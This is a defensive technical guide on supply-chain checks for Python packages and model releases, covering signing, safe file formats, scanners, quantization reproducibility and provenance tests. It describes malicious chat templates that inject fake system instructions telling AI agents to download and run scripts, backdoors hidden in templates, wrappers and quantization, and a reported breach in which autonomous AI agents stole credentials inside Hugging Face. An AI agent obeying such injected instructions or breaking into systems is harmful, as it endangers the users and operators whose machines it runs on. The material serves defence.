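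The signatures were in place by October, but they were designed to stop attackers outside the release pipeline. Dholakia and Jaff had wanted users to be protected against stolen registry passwords, altered files in a registry and moved tags. An attacker who controls the pipeline can use it to sign anything. In November LiteLLM replaced its stored signing key with keyless signing, which left one fewer secret to steal. But keyless signing would probably have accepted version 1.107.0 as well, because LiteLLM's own workflow requested the certificate.

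Help Net Security reports that the build records for the container image listed a lookalike repository, "Berri-AI/litellm", as the source. An exact comparison with the real repository's name would therefore have rejected the image, even though its signature was valid. This is the best argument in either case for checking the build record as well as the signer. The comparison can't be relied on to catch every such attack, however, because an attacker with the owner's rights could have committed the malware to the real repository for a few minutes, and the record would then have listed the correct source.

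A rule requiring two people to approve each change might not have helped either, since the attacker had three accounts. SLSA's source track offers a better chance of detection. A project that switches off a required control can't claim that the control was continuously in force, and a recipient who asks for the source record should see the gap. Tying approval to a physical device, as LiteLLM did until that week, seems better still, because a remote attacker with a stolen token can't press the button on the device.

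Comparing the package with its source works in both cases. LiteLLM found no malicious code on its main branch in March, and IT-Administrator reports that the official source tag for 1.107.0 was also clean. The October package also contained compiled code, which is hard to compare, but the malware started from files named "cook.pth" and "sitecustomize.py". If neither file belongs in the source, comparing file names would reveal them.

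The weakness of this check is timing, because nobody who installed the package automatically at noon on 21 October would have compared it by hand first. The list of approved hashes takes less work and acts immediately, because the installer refuses any file whose hash isn't on it. A new version has to wait until somebody has looked at it, and a waiting period before adoption works similarly.

### The xz case: harmful code from a trusted maintainer

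In both LiteLLM attacks, the published package differed from the source its developers had approved. The attack on xz, a compression library, came from one of its own developers. Someone using the name Jia Tan began contributing to the project in 2021, gained the trust of its overworked maintainer and became a co-maintainer who could publish releases. In February and March 2024, Jia Tan released versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1 with a backdoor that could let the attacker run commands on some Linux servers through the remote login service without logging in.

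The malicious code was hidden in compressed files that looked like test data, and a few lines in a build script extracted it. Enyedi cites a count of nearly 30,000 Debian and Ubuntu packages that depend on xz directly or indirectly. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, discovered the backdoor in late March after noticing that logins on his test machine were taking about half a second too long. By then the backdoor had reached the development versions of several Linux distributions, but few production systems.

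Every identity check would have accepted these releases, because they were signed with the right person's key and it had not been stolen. Rebuilding would not have helped either, because a distribution that recompiled the release archive would have reproduced the backdoor exactly.

Comparing the release archive with the public repository would have raised an alarm, because the crucial lines of the build script were only in the archive, although the disguised test files were in both. A hosted service that built the archive from the repository would have left those lines out, which is a point in favour of SLSA's build track. But the attacker had permission to commit to the repository and could have put the lines there, at a somewhat higher risk of being noticed. The package would then have contained a backdoor even though every field in its build record was accurate.

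The only remaining defence is for somebody else to read the code. SLSA's source level 4 requires a second reviewer, which is difficult for a project with one or two tired volunteers. Enyedi proposes repositories in which people review each module for security before certifying it. This addresses the right problem, but it would take considerable work, and reviewers could still miss an attack. The xz payload was in binary files that a reviewer could easily have mistaken for ordinary test data.

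### How widely people publish and check attestations

PyPI has accepted attestations since November 2024, but by its own count, fewer than one in five files uploaded in 2025 had one. Popular packages don't necessarily have them either. LiteLLM, which now has about 23 million downloads a week, was still publishing with stored passwords in March 2026.

Verification is further behind. PyPI checks each attestation on upload and rejects it if the signer isn't the project's registered publisher. But when PyPI introduced attestations, pip, the standard installer for Python packages, did not check them, so users needed a separate tool to do so. npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, has a command that verifies signatures and build records, but users have to remember to run it. Many valid attestations have therefore probably never been checked by a user.

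Without waiting for the installers to improve, the team can record the expected repository and workflow for each package in its registry, or "none" if the project publishes no attestations, and have the registry compare every new version with that entry. Where the entry is "none", the team has to rely on approved hashes and a comparison with the source. That may be too much work for hundreds of packages, so it makes sense to begin with those that handle credentials, such as LiteLLM.

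## Checking a model release before loading it

A team can compare a Python package with its source code, but nobody can read 140 GB of model weights and see whether they are right. Models do have one advantage over packages. The weights are only numbers, so the team can load them without running any code from the publisher. For a release on a hub such as Hugging Face, the checks go in this order:

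1. Confirm that the account on the hub belongs to the intended publisher.
2. Choose an exact revision, and download that one to an isolated machine.
3. Verify the publisher's signature over all the files.
4. Check that the weights are in a format that can't run code.
5. Scan the files, including the chat template.
6. Load the model without permission to run code from the repository.

The signature check comes before the scan because it hashes the files without interpreting them. Scanners and loaders have to interpret the files, and a malformed file can exploit a bug in the program that does so.

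Researchers found several malicious models on Hugging Face in 2026, and different steps of the check catch different models. HiddenLayer reported the fake OpenAI Privacy Filter in May. The security company JFrog reported two models from one account on 24 November, and three days later the malspark project reported five more from two accounts, "Mir2k" and "timdedid".

| Case | What the attacker did | Step that catches it |
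|---|---|---|
| Fake Privacy Filter | Copied a real model's description and told users to run a script | 1 |
| JFrog's first model | Put code where the loading software might run it | 4 and 6 |
| JFrog's second model | Uploaded code with no weights at all | 6 |
| Mir2k's two models | Hid a program behind the weights, then changed the chat template | 5 |
| timdedid's three models | Put instructions for AI agents in the chat template | 5 |

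### The account and the revision

OpenAI released the real Privacy Filter in April 2026 as "openai/privacy-filter", according to The Hacker News (2026). The impostor used "Open-OSS/privacy-filter". The team should find the right account by following a link from OpenAI's own website to the hub. Searching on the hub is riskier, since the fake had reached the top of the trending list. A link from a hub page to OpenAI's site is no evidence that the page is genuine, because the impostor's page linked to OpenAI's real documentation.

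The later steps would have been less reliable here. HiddenLayer found that the script fetched its command from a public text-sharing page, so the attacker could change the malware without changing the repository, and a repository scan would have missed the final program. Blocking repository code in the loading library would not have helped either, because users who followed the instructions would run the script themselves. HiddenLayer also found six repositories under another account with nearly the same script and names borrowed from well-known model families such as DeepSeek and Qwen.

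A hub repository can change after the team has examined it. Every change creates a new revision with its own identifier, and a download that doesn't specify a revision gets the latest. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026), which relays malspark's findings, reports that Mir2k's models had harmless chat templates until 26 November, when the attacker replaced both with malicious ones. Anyone who had pinned an earlier revision would still have had a file containing a hidden program, but not the template meant to start it.

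Pinning a revision protects the team from later changes by whoever controls the account, but the team still relies on the hub to deliver the right files for that revision.

### The OpenSSF signature

The OpenSSF format uses one signature to cover a list of hashes of all the files. The list and its signature are in a separate file beside the model, so the publisher doesn't have to repackage anything (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025, *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*).

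IBM puts a single signature on a list of file hashes, which lets users detect files mixed from different releases. If IBM signed each file separately, a dishonest distributor could combine this year's weights with last year's chat template, and both signatures would be valid. With the signed list, the old template's hash doesn't match the entry for the new release.

The format lets publishers choose what kind of key to use, and this choice determines what the recipient needs beforehand:

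| Publisher's choice | What the recipient needs beforehand | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| A bare key pair | The public key | Getting the key from a trustworthy place, and replacing it after a theft |
| A self-signed certificate | The certificate itself | The same, since no authority vouches for it |
| A company's own certificate authority | The authority's root certificate | Suits use within a company better than public releases |
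| Keyless signing with Sigstore | The signer's identity and login provider | Relying on Sigstore and the login provider |

For a keyless signature on the Granite model, the team would run a command of this form:

```
model_signing verify granite-model/ \
  --signature model.sig \
  --identity "<the signer's address at ibm.com>" \
  --identity_provider "<the login provider IBM names>"
```

Both expected values should come from IBM's documentation. The team should also check that every file in the folder is on the signed list, since the signature covers only the files the publisher listed. An extra Python file could be enough to compromise the server in step 6.

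IBM and NVIDIA are the clearest examples of developers that sign their models. Hubs seem to be further behind. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, which announced version 1.0 of the signing tool, suggested that Hugging Face or Kaggle could verify a signature when someone uploads a model and show the result on the model's page. Hugging Face does let users sign individual changes to a repository with a personal key, but these signatures use a different format, and the "verified" label comes from the hub. The team should expect most models to have no publisher's signature.

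CoSAI (2025) distinguishes three levels of maturity in model signing. At level 1, the publisher signs the model's files, which establishes their origin and integrity. At level 2, signatures also link the model to those it depends on, such as the base model it was fine-tuned from. At level 3, publishers add signed statements in a fixed structure that a program can check against the recipient's policy. IBM's signature over the Granite files meets level 1. The OpenSSF format didn't go much further when Maruseac and colleagues described it in June 2025, as fields for training data and other details were still future work. Level 1 is enough for step 3, and a team that insisted on level 3 today would probably have very few models to choose from.

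### The cost of hashing

A model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 GB if each parameter uses two bytes. If the server reads and hashes 2 GB per second, the check takes 70 seconds. Downloading the same model at one gigabit per second takes almost 19 minutes, so the check adds little to the time needed to admit the model.

Hashing speed varies between machines. Spoczynski and Melara (2025) say in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* that an ordinary processor can need several minutes to hash 100 GB with SHA-256, the usual hash function for signing. At 2 GB per second it would take 50 seconds. Slow storage or a processor without special instructions for SHA-256 could account for the difference. Publishers usually split large models into many files, so the team can hash several at once if the disk can keep up.

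*Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) moves the hashing to the GPU. It divides a model into blocks of 8,192 bytes, hashes thousands of blocks at once, and combines the results in pairs until one value is left. Its fastest design was between 11 and 269 times as fast as a CPU. The top figure is for SHA-3, which most CPUs compute slowly. For SHA-256, the speedup ranged from 1.1 to 30 times across all designs and models, which is the more relevant range for a team that verifies OpenSSF signatures.

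Spoczynski and Melara of Intel propose a similar method and say that it reduces signing from minutes to seconds. They also claim that it takes less than a millisecond per gigabyte. That second claim looks optimistic, because they give the speed of GPU memory as 1 TB per second or more, and at 1 TB per second, reading a gigabyte alone takes a millisecond. Sentry's measurements are better evidence of what a GPU can do.

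A 30-fold speedup would cut the team's 70 seconds to a little over two, but only if the storage could supply the data that quickly. A disk that reads 2 GB per second takes 70 seconds to load the model, however fast the hashing is. Sentry's largest test model had 1.6 billion parameters, so it is also unclear how well the method works for a model spread over several GPUs. Sentry's combined hash differs from the ordinary SHA-256 of the same data, so the publisher would have to sign the combined value.

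The stronger argument for checking on the GPU is that somebody with access to the server could change a file after the team verifies it on disk but before the team loads it. Gan and Ghodsi mention an intern who sabotaged models inside ByteDance, and they want users to check a model every time they load it, in the memory from which it will run. For a team that restarts its servers a few times a month, repeating the ordinary check just before each load is probably enough.

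### File formats

For years, users of PyTorch, the most popular library for training models, saved weights with pickle, Python's general format for storing objects. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the objects, and some of these can call a function by name. An attacker can choose a function that runs commands on the machine while the file is loading, before anyone has prompted the model.

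Safetensors removes this danger. A safetensors file starts with a table listing the name, shape and position of each tensor (a block of weights), and the rest is numbers. The loader copies the numbers into memory without running any code from the file. GGUF also stores the weights as plain data, but it puts the tokenizer, the chat template and other settings in the same file.

| Format | What the loader does | What an attacker can still use |
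|---|---|---|
| Pickle | Follows instructions that can run code | The weights file itself |
| Safetensors | Copies numbers to the listed positions | Custom code, settings and templates in other files |
| GGUF | Reads the settings, then copies the numbers | The template and settings inside the file, and unread space at its end |

If the publisher offers a model only as pickle files, the team can convert them to safetensors. Conversion involves loading the pickle files, so the team should do it on an isolated machine that holds no passwords. PyTorch 2.6 and later versions refuse by default to call arbitrary functions from a pickle file, which makes the conversion safer. The converted files will have new hashes, and the publisher's signature will no longer cover them.

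No format can exclude a backdoor in the weights, because a backdoor consists of ordinary numbers too.

### What scanners miss

Hugging Face scans uploaded files. One of its tools, Picklescan, searches pickle files for dangerous function calls without running them. In February 2025, researchers from the security company ReversingLabs found two malicious models on the hub. PointGuard AI's *Malicious ML Models Discovered on Hugging Face* explains that the attackers had evaded Picklescan by compressing the files in the 7z format. Heise online's *Hugging Face* also covered the case.

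*Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026) describes a cruder case from March 2026. A repository that claimed to hold a Qwen2 language model contained a single malicious pickle file. After three days and 108 downloads, each of the hub's scanners had either reported no issue or not yet scanned the file. Checking the file size would have shown that it wasn't the model, because 10.2 KB is far too small for the weights of any language model.

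Mir2k's files were harder to recognise. According to ThreatRoundup, the attacker added an 11.47 MB Windows program after the last block of weights, in a part of the file that the software for running GGUF models doesn't read. One copy was compressed, so it had no recognisable file signature. Antivirus programs and pickle scanners raised no alert. But a GGUF file lists the position and size of every block, so a program can calculate where the file should end and report anything beyond it. Malspark's free scanner, gguf-radar, checks for such extra data and examines the chat template. 黃 (2026), in *免費本地AI藏致命木馬*, adds that safetensors doesn't allow extra data at the end, although its separate template files can still be attacked.

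Malspark scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that 226,310 of them held GGUF files, and that malspark found five malicious ones. A scanner that caught all five but also flagged 0.1% of the harmless GGUF repositories would raise about 226 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 46 would be real. A reviewer would have to examine each alarm by hand, and after dismissing 40 false ones could easily dismiss a real one.

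This problem affects the hub but not the team. If the team admits 50 models a year, the same scanner would raise one false alarm in 20 years. The team can therefore use a much stricter scanner than the hub can, including one that stops every file with an unfamiliar template. The five finds are a minimum, because they exclude anything that malspark's scanner missed.

### Code from the repository

Some models have a design that the loading library doesn't support, so their publishers supply Python code and point to it in the configuration file. Transformers, Hugging Face's main library for running models, runs this code only if the user turns on the "trust_remote_code" option. *A Rusty Link in the AI Supply Chain* (Ding, Fu and colleagues, 2025) examines such configuration files as a way to run unauthorised code.

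The attacker in the JFrog case tried this method and two others, according to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026), which relays JFrog's account. The first model, which imitated a small Llama model, had a configuration file that pointed to malicious Python code. The code would run this way only for users who had switched on "trust_remote_code". The same code was also in two pickle files, and the chat template was written to break out of the restricted environment in which transformers processes templates. Current versions of PyTorch and transformers block the pickle and template attacks by default, but some other inference servers process templates without any restriction.

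Five hours later the same account published a model that contained only code and no weights. Hugging Face showed no warning because there was no pickle file to scan. It disabled all 13 of the account's repositories the same day. JFrog found no victims apart from the attacker, whose AI agent had tested the first model on its own machine and uploaded its own passwords.

The code sent stolen passwords to a repository on Hugging Face. Many companies let their model servers connect to Hugging Face, so a firewall might not have flagged the traffic. The team can allow its servers to download from Hugging Face but not upload to it, or better, let them connect only to the internal registry.

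Leaving "trust_remote_code" off is the most important part of step 6, but it only works if the library enforces the setting. Infosecurity Magazine's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* describes flaws in diffusers, a library for image models, that let a repository run code anyway. In one, the library ran a file named "None.py" that its safety check overlooked. In another, the library read the configuration file twice, about 0.3 seconds apart, and checked only the first copy. An attacker could change the file between the two reads and change it back afterwards. Pinning the revision should prevent this, because the library would then read the same version both times.

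Another variant worked when the library loaded a model from the local disk, so downloading the model first would not have helped. Version 0.38.0 fixed these flaws on 1 May 2026. As an extra safeguard, the team can delete every Python file from a release unless somebody has read it and the model needs it. The team should verify the publisher's signature before deleting anything, then make its own signed list of the remaining files.

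### Chat templates and metadata

A chat template is a small program. Even if the software prevents it from accessing anything else on the machine, it can add text to the conversation that the user never sees. Hodgkinson, in *Trust at Inference Time*, points out that this kind of backdoor requires no retraining and works even if nobody has tampered with the weights.

Pillar Security (2025) demonstrated the attack on GGUF files. The template can be written to add malicious instructions only for certain prompts, so it looks harmless in casual testing. Pillar also found that an attacker could make the hub's page show a clean template while the downloaded file contained a different one. Hugging Face and LM Studio, which makes a program for running models locally, didn't class this as a vulnerability in their platforms, in effect leaving users to check the models they download.

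The five models found in November 2026 used both variations of this idea. Mir2k's new template made the model start every reply with a line of PowerShell code, which would unpack and run the hidden program if the user pasted it into a terminal. Timdedid's template targeted AI agents with command-line access. If a message contained the words "What is", the template added a fake system instruction to download and run a script, which an agent might do without asking anyone. Faisal reports that the five models had 2,807 downloads before Hugging Face removed them, and notes that this is not the number of people who downloaded them.

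To catch such changes, the team should extract the template from the downloaded file and compare it with the one in the original developer's release. Many harmless copies differ from the original because somebody fixed a mistake, so a person has to read the differences. Running a few sample conversations through both templates is quicker, but it could miss a trigger that isn't in the samples. The safest solution is to ignore the template in the file and give the software a reviewed one. The program llama.cpp, which is commonly used to run GGUF models, allows this.

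In August 2026, *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* described an attack that splits its trigger between two files. One is a wrapper, a script that prepares prompts and edits the model's answers, and it contains a hidden marker. The other is a metadata file that holds a keyed hash of the marker and an ordinary hash of the wrapper. When the wrapper runs, it recalculates both hashes and alters the answer if they match the stored values. In tests on fifteen models, the researchers compared this attack with simpler versions that put the whole trigger in one file. Anyone who inspected that file could find the trigger, but in the split version neither file looked suspicious by itself.

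The attack is less practical than it sounds because the keyed hash requires a secret key, which somebody has to supply on the machine where the wrapper runs. A stranger who uploads files to a hub can't normally do that, so the design suits an insider or a dishonest supplier who also installs the system. The wrapper is also a program from the repository, and the team has already decided not to run those. Still, the researchers' broader concern about unsigned text files doesn't depend on the secret key, since Timdedid needed only a template.

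Even a signature over the whole release doesn't protect users if the publisher wrote the malicious template, as Mir2k and timdedid did, so somebody has to read the template text when a model comes from an unknown account.

### The July breach and independent signatures

In July 2026, autonomous agents running on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's production systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the attack began with a malicious dataset that made one of the company's processing machines run code. The agents then stole credentials and moved into several internal clusters. SC Media's *Hugging Face uses GLM 5.2 to investigate AI agent-driven cyberattack* adds that the agents accessed some internal datasets.

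Hugging Face reported "no evidence of tampering with public, user-facing models, datasets, or Spaces" (Spaces are applications that it hosts). It made a stronger claim about its own container images and software packages, saying it had verified that they were clean. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) used the weaker wording for both. An investigation can find no evidence of tampering without comparing every file with a known-good copy. Hugging Face knows what its own packages should contain, but it probably has no independent record to compare against for most of the millions of models that other people have uploaded.

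There is no sign that the agents altered a model. But if an intruder replaced a Granite model's files and the hashes shown on the hub, IBM's signature would no longer match the files, and the intruder couldn't make a valid new one without also taking over IBM's signing identity.

To benefit from this, the team has to verify the signature on its own machine, because an intruder could also fake a "verified" label on the model's page. Sigstore lets users verify signatures themselves or trust the hub. It also suggests that hubs could sign models whose publishers haven't. A hub's signature would help detect changes made after the upload, but an intruder who reached the hub's signing system could sign altered files.

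For unsigned models, the team can use the hashes it recorded at admission. If it admitted a model in June, it can download the same revision again in August and compare the hashes. A difference shows that the files on the hub have changed, while a match rules out a change since June but not an earlier one. If the team first downloaded the model after the breach, it can look for a second copy to compare on the publisher's own website or another hub. This check is weaker than a signature because the second copy may have come from the first.

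## Checking quantized, fine-tuned and merged copies

IBM's signature covers the Granite weights IBM released, but the server in the worked example runs a GGUF file that a third party made from them. The file's hash can't match any hash on IBM's signed list, and a signature by the converter wouldn't prove that the file was made from IBM's release.

To confirm that a quantized copy came from a particular model, somebody has to repeat the quantization and compare the results. Fine-tuning is much harder to repeat, so people mostly check fine-tuned models with statistical tests of whether one model descends from another. They use the same tests for merged models, which combine the weights of several others.

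### What quantization does to a block of weights

Developers usually release weights with 16 bits each. A 4-bit format divides the weights into small blocks and replaces each weight with a whole-number code. Each block also stores a scale, and multiplying the scale by the code gives back an approximate weight. Here is a simplified block of four weights, with codes from −8 to 7 and two possible scales:

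| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.31 | −0.12 | 0.05 | −0.44 | |
| Codes at scale 0.055 | 6 | −2 | 1 | −8 | |
| Restored weights | 0.330 | −0.110 | 0.055 | −0.440 | 0.000525 |
| Codes at scale 0.063 | 5 | −2 | 1 | −7 | |
| Restored weights | 0.315 | −0.126 | 0.063 | −0.441 | 0.000231 |

The quantizing program picks the scale with the smallest error, so it would choose 0.063. Many converters first run the model on sample text to estimate how much each weight matters, and store the result in an importance matrix, or imatrix. If weight 3 counted ten times as much as the others, the error would be about 0.00075 for 0.055 and 0.00175 for 0.063. The program would then choose 0.055, and two of the four codes would change. A tiny rounding difference can also change the chosen scale, and therefore the codes, when two scales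 have nearly equal errors.

*What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, by Wei-Liang Liu and Cheng-Yen Tsai, identifies five inputs that determine the quantized file:

| Input | In the case of the Granite copy |
|---|---|
| Source weights | IBM's release, first converted to an unquantized GGUF file |
| Recipe | The precision chosen for each tensor |
| Calibration data | The imatrix, if the converter used one |
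| Other files | Tokenizer, chat template and metadata |
| Build environment | The quantizing program's version, the compiler and its settings, and the type of processor |

### The October 2026 study of popular GGUF files

In August 2026 Liu and Tsai took the 200 GGUF repositories on Hugging Face with the most downloads over 30 days. Two had no GGUF weights, which left 198 repositories from 61 publishers. They picked one file from each, preferably the popular 4-bit version called Q4_K_M, and read its header without downloading the rest. They then put four questions to each file:

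1. Can an outsider get the full-precision weights?
2. Does the file record which program and version quantized it?
3. Can an outsider get the imatrix, if there is any sign of one?
4. Does the file record anything about the build environment?

None of the 198 files passed. An outsider could get both the weights and any imatrix for 148 of them, counting a public release of the declared base model as the source. The number falls to 111 if the repository must supply a full-precision GGUF file. Every file failed questions 2 and 4 because GGUF has no standard field for either answer.

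The zero is therefore less striking, because no file could have passed on its metadata alone. The search of the model cards is more informative because publishers can write anything in them. Only 19 of the 198 cards named the llama.cpp release used to make the file, and none stated the compiler or the type of processor.

Reproducing the files is possible, however. Liu and Tsai tried to re-derive eight of them by repeating the conversion and checking for a bit-for-bit match. The files came from four repositories by one publisher, bartowski, who discloses more than most. They compared only the weights, because the quantizing program writes local file paths into the metadata. Q8_0 in the table is an 8-bit format.

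| Files | Matches using the model card alone | Matches on x86 with the omitted settings | Matches on ARM with the omitted settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Qwen3.5 models, Q4_K_M | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Three Qwen3.5 models, Q8_0 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Q8_0 | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Q4_K_M | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 |
| Total | 1 of 8 | 7 of 8 | 5 of 8 |

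The first omitted setting was the recipe. The cards gave only a label such as "Q4_K_M", but the publisher had kept some tensors at higher precision than the standard recipe does. The actual recipe is easy to recover from the header of the published file, which lists the precision of every tensor. The card for an IBM model, granite-4.2-3b, had the same omission. On x86, 263 of the model's 363 tensors matched with the card alone, and all 363 matched with the recipe.

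The second was a compiler setting. Some processors can calculate a × b + c in one step and round once, while others round after the multiplication and again after the addition. This tiny difference can change which scale the search selects as best. When Liu and Tsai quantized one model in four formats on an Apple ARM machine and an x86 Linux machine, the default builds produced different files on the two machines for three of the formats. After they compiled the program with `-ffp-contract=off`, which forbids the one-step calculation, all four formats matched. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose by 0.06%, which is within the measurement error. A developer had already traced the problem to this setting and proposed changing llama.cpp's default, but the proposal was still open in September 2026.

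Even with both settings, some files didn't match. On ARM, two of the 8-bit files differed in a single tensor, where blocks of zeros were encoded differently but represented the same values. The file that failed everywhere came from an older release of llama.cpp, which adapts its code to the processor of the machine that builds it. The best attempt matched 170 of its 339 tensors.

The imatrix is a bigger obstacle. The trial used the publisher's own copy, but when Liu and Tsai recalculated it for the smallest model from the same text, none of its 186 entries had exactly the same values. Using the new imatrix changed 141 of the model's 335 tensors. A converter therefore has to publish the imatrix itself, since naming the text isn't enough.

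The earlier conversion to GGUF also needs checking. The trial began with the publisher's unquantized GGUF files, which the original developers hadn't signed, and whoever converted the weights could have tampered with them. For one Qwen model, Liu and Tsai repeated the conversion from the developer's own files and got an identical result. The team would have to do the same with IBM's signed files to connect the copy it is checking to IBM's signature.

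### Near matches, malicious originals and partial checks

If the team can't find the right settings, accepting a file that is almost the same as its own conversion could let tampering go undetected. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, honest 4-bit builds differed in about 0.22% of the weights, nearly always by very little. A rule lenient enough to accept all the honest builds in the study would also have missed up to about two million small changes scattered evenly through the model.

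An attacker who chooses the changes carefully needs far fewer of them. Liu and Tsai made small changes to the weights for a single token, which led the model to complete "the opposite of hot is" with "hot", and none of their statistical checks detected the tampering. So a near match is weak evidence that a model is intact, and the team should require an exact match.

An exact match proves only that the conversion was faithful. In the 2025 attack Mind the Gap, the publisher prepares full-precision weights that seem normal until somebody quantizes them. A faithful conversion then produces the backdoored model, and so does every attempt to re-derive it. Liu and Tsai say their method cannot detect this attack, and that a published imatrix might itself have been chosen to do harm. The team should therefore run its behavioural tests on the quantized file, even if it has already tested the original.

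Liu and Tsai propose making re-derivation routine by having converters sign a list of all five inputs, with hashes of the source weights and imatrix. Independent rebuilders would repeat the conversion and publish signed results in a transparency log, where users could look them up instead of repeating the conversion themselves. If the settings give a unique output, one honest rebuilder is enough to expose a false copy. None of the signing and attestation formats they examined requires the imatrix or enough detail about the build environment.

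Checking a random sample of a quantized file can save some computation, but the checker still needs the whole original model to confirm that it matches the signed hash. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the original is 14 GB, and GGUF's 4-bit formats store the weights in about 27 million superblocks of 256 weights each. If an attacker has changed m of N superblocks and a checker re-derives k of them at random, the chance of finding a change is approximately 1 − e^(−km/N). With 100 altered superblocks, the checker has to re-derive about 810,000 for a 95% chance of finding a change. If only one is altered, the same chance requires re-deriving 95% of the file.

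### Comparing the outputs of two models

Suppose somebody offers the team a fine-tuned model and claims it started from Granite. Repeating the fine-tuning would require the data and the exact training setup, so the team needs another way to test the claim.

The simplest method is to compare the outputs of the suspected parent and child models. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, give both models the same random prompts and count how often they choose the same next token. Because unrelated models also agree sometimes, they also measure the child's agreement with a set of unrelated control models. For each control, the null hypothesis is that the child agrees with the suspected parent no more often than with that control. They conclude that the child descends from the parent only if they can reject all of these hypotheses, using a correction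 that keeps the overall risk of a chance rejection at 5%.

On more than 600 models of up to 4 billion parameters, the test found 80–90% of the true pairs, and 90–95% of the parents it declared were correct. The 5% level doesn't cover every kind of error, because the hypotheses are about similarity, and two models trained on similar data can resemble each other without shared descent. This is why using more prompts produced more false parents as well as more true ones. The results also depend heavily on the choice of controls. With four controls picked at random, 55% of the declared parents were correct on one benchmark and fewer than 10% on the other, which had more varied models.

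Checking a model against more possible parents makes a false alarm more likely. Qiu, Zeng and colleagues therefore test all the candidates together in *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026). Their null hypothesis is that every candidate is equally distant from the model. If they reject it, they move the closest candidate to a list of probable ancestors and test the rest again. Given enough prompts, the list should include every true ancestor at least 95% of the time. With two true ancestors among 50 candidates, the list included both in 96% of cases and averaged 2.1 models. They used 100,000 prompts by default, while Nikolić and colleagues used 3,000 for their results.

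The guarantee mainly protects against missing an ancestor. Unrelated candidates can also differ in how closely they resemble a model, which makes the null hypothesis false even though none of them is the parent. This seems to have caused few errors, since precision and recall were both above 0.97 when Qiu and colleagues tested whether a model had any parent on the list.

### Comparing the weights

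A team that has both sets of weights can get stronger evidence. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of the null hypothesis that two models began training from independent random weights. Each layer of a model contains thousands of hidden units, and reordering them doesn't change the output as long as their connections move with them. The random starting weights don't favour any order. So if two models are unrelated, the unit in the second that best matches unit 17 in the first could be in any position in the layer, but if one model came from the other, it will probably be unit 17. The test pairs up the units and calculates how likely such an orderly pairing would be by chance, which gives an exact p-value.

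Among 21 models with the same architecture, the test identified all 69 related pairs, with p-values too small for the computer to represent. One of the models had been trained on 750 billion additional tokens after being copied from its parent. The experiments also give a reason for caution about comparing outputs, because CodeLlama was further from its parent, Llama 2, by a common measure of output difference than two independently trained models were.

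Anyone who wants to hide a model's origin can defeat this test by shuffling the model's hidden units. Zhu and colleagues' second test compares the pairings found in two parts of the same layer, because an attacker has to shuffle both parts in the same way to keep the model working. This test still worked after the researchers retrained individual layers from scratch, but it does not give an exact error rate.

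*modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) describes the most convenient option for the team's GGUF file, a free tool. It reads a sample of 100–300 MB from a typical 7-billion-parameter model, converts any quantized codes back to approximate weights, and compares them with a database of 37 base models. The check takes about two minutes without a GPU. On one of the tool's measures, where identical weights score 1, a 4-bit copy of Mistral 7B scored 0.998 against the original and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape.

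The tool found the right parent for all 13 models in its main benchmark and gave no false alarms in 107 unrelated pairs. This evidence is encouraging but limited. The tool's developers ran the benchmark themselves, and even if the pairs were independent, the true false-alarm rate could be almost 3%.

More seriously, the tool can't reliably distinguish a plain quantized copy from a lightly fine-tuned one at 4 bits. A high score would support the converter's claim that the file came from Granite, but it wouldn't rule out that the converter had also trained the model a little, perhaps to add a backdoor.

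The tool can also estimate how much each parent model contributed to a merged model. Most merging methods take something close to a weighted average of the parents' weights, so the tool searches for the proportions that best reproduce the merged model. For one merge with published proportions of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, it estimated 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291, but still classed the result as ambiguous, partly because two of the parents had changed from their common base in nearly the same way. The user has to supply the candidate parents, and if a true parent is missing, the estimated proportions can be badly misleading.

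### How a model can lose the traces of its origin

Retraining weakens the output tests first. Heavy training on new and varied data can change a copy's answers so much that they match the parent's no more often than the controls' answers do. Nikolić and colleagues evaluated their test only in cases where nobody was trying to evade it.

Some developers plant a fingerprint in advance, typically by training the model to give a secret answer to a secret prompt, but these fingerprints are often fragile. *KinGuard* (2026) reports that fine-tuning erased one of them, Chain&Hash, and made another, IF-SFT, unreliable, while merging quickly removed both. *DNF* (2026) found that HashChain's success rate fell to 0% after fine-tuning and that the fingerprint largely disappeared in some half-and-half merges, but that the IF method survived fine-tuning completely. *From Bits to Beliefs* (2026) found that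 several fingerprints faded when the marked model was only a small part of a merge. Each paper introduces a new method and reports that it beat the older ones, so independent comparisons would be more convincing. The team should conclude very little from a missing fingerprint.

The weight tests cannot detect distillation, in which a developer trains a new model, the student, on the answers of an existing one, the teacher. The student has its own random starting weights, so Zhu and colleagues count the two as independent by definition. The teacher's owner can leave a trace by slightly biasing the teacher's word choices in a way the student will learn. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (2026) reports a p-value of 0.01 for its test for this bias, compared with 0.09 for an earlier method at the same answer quality. But this works only if the owner introduced the bias before the student's developer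 collected the answers.

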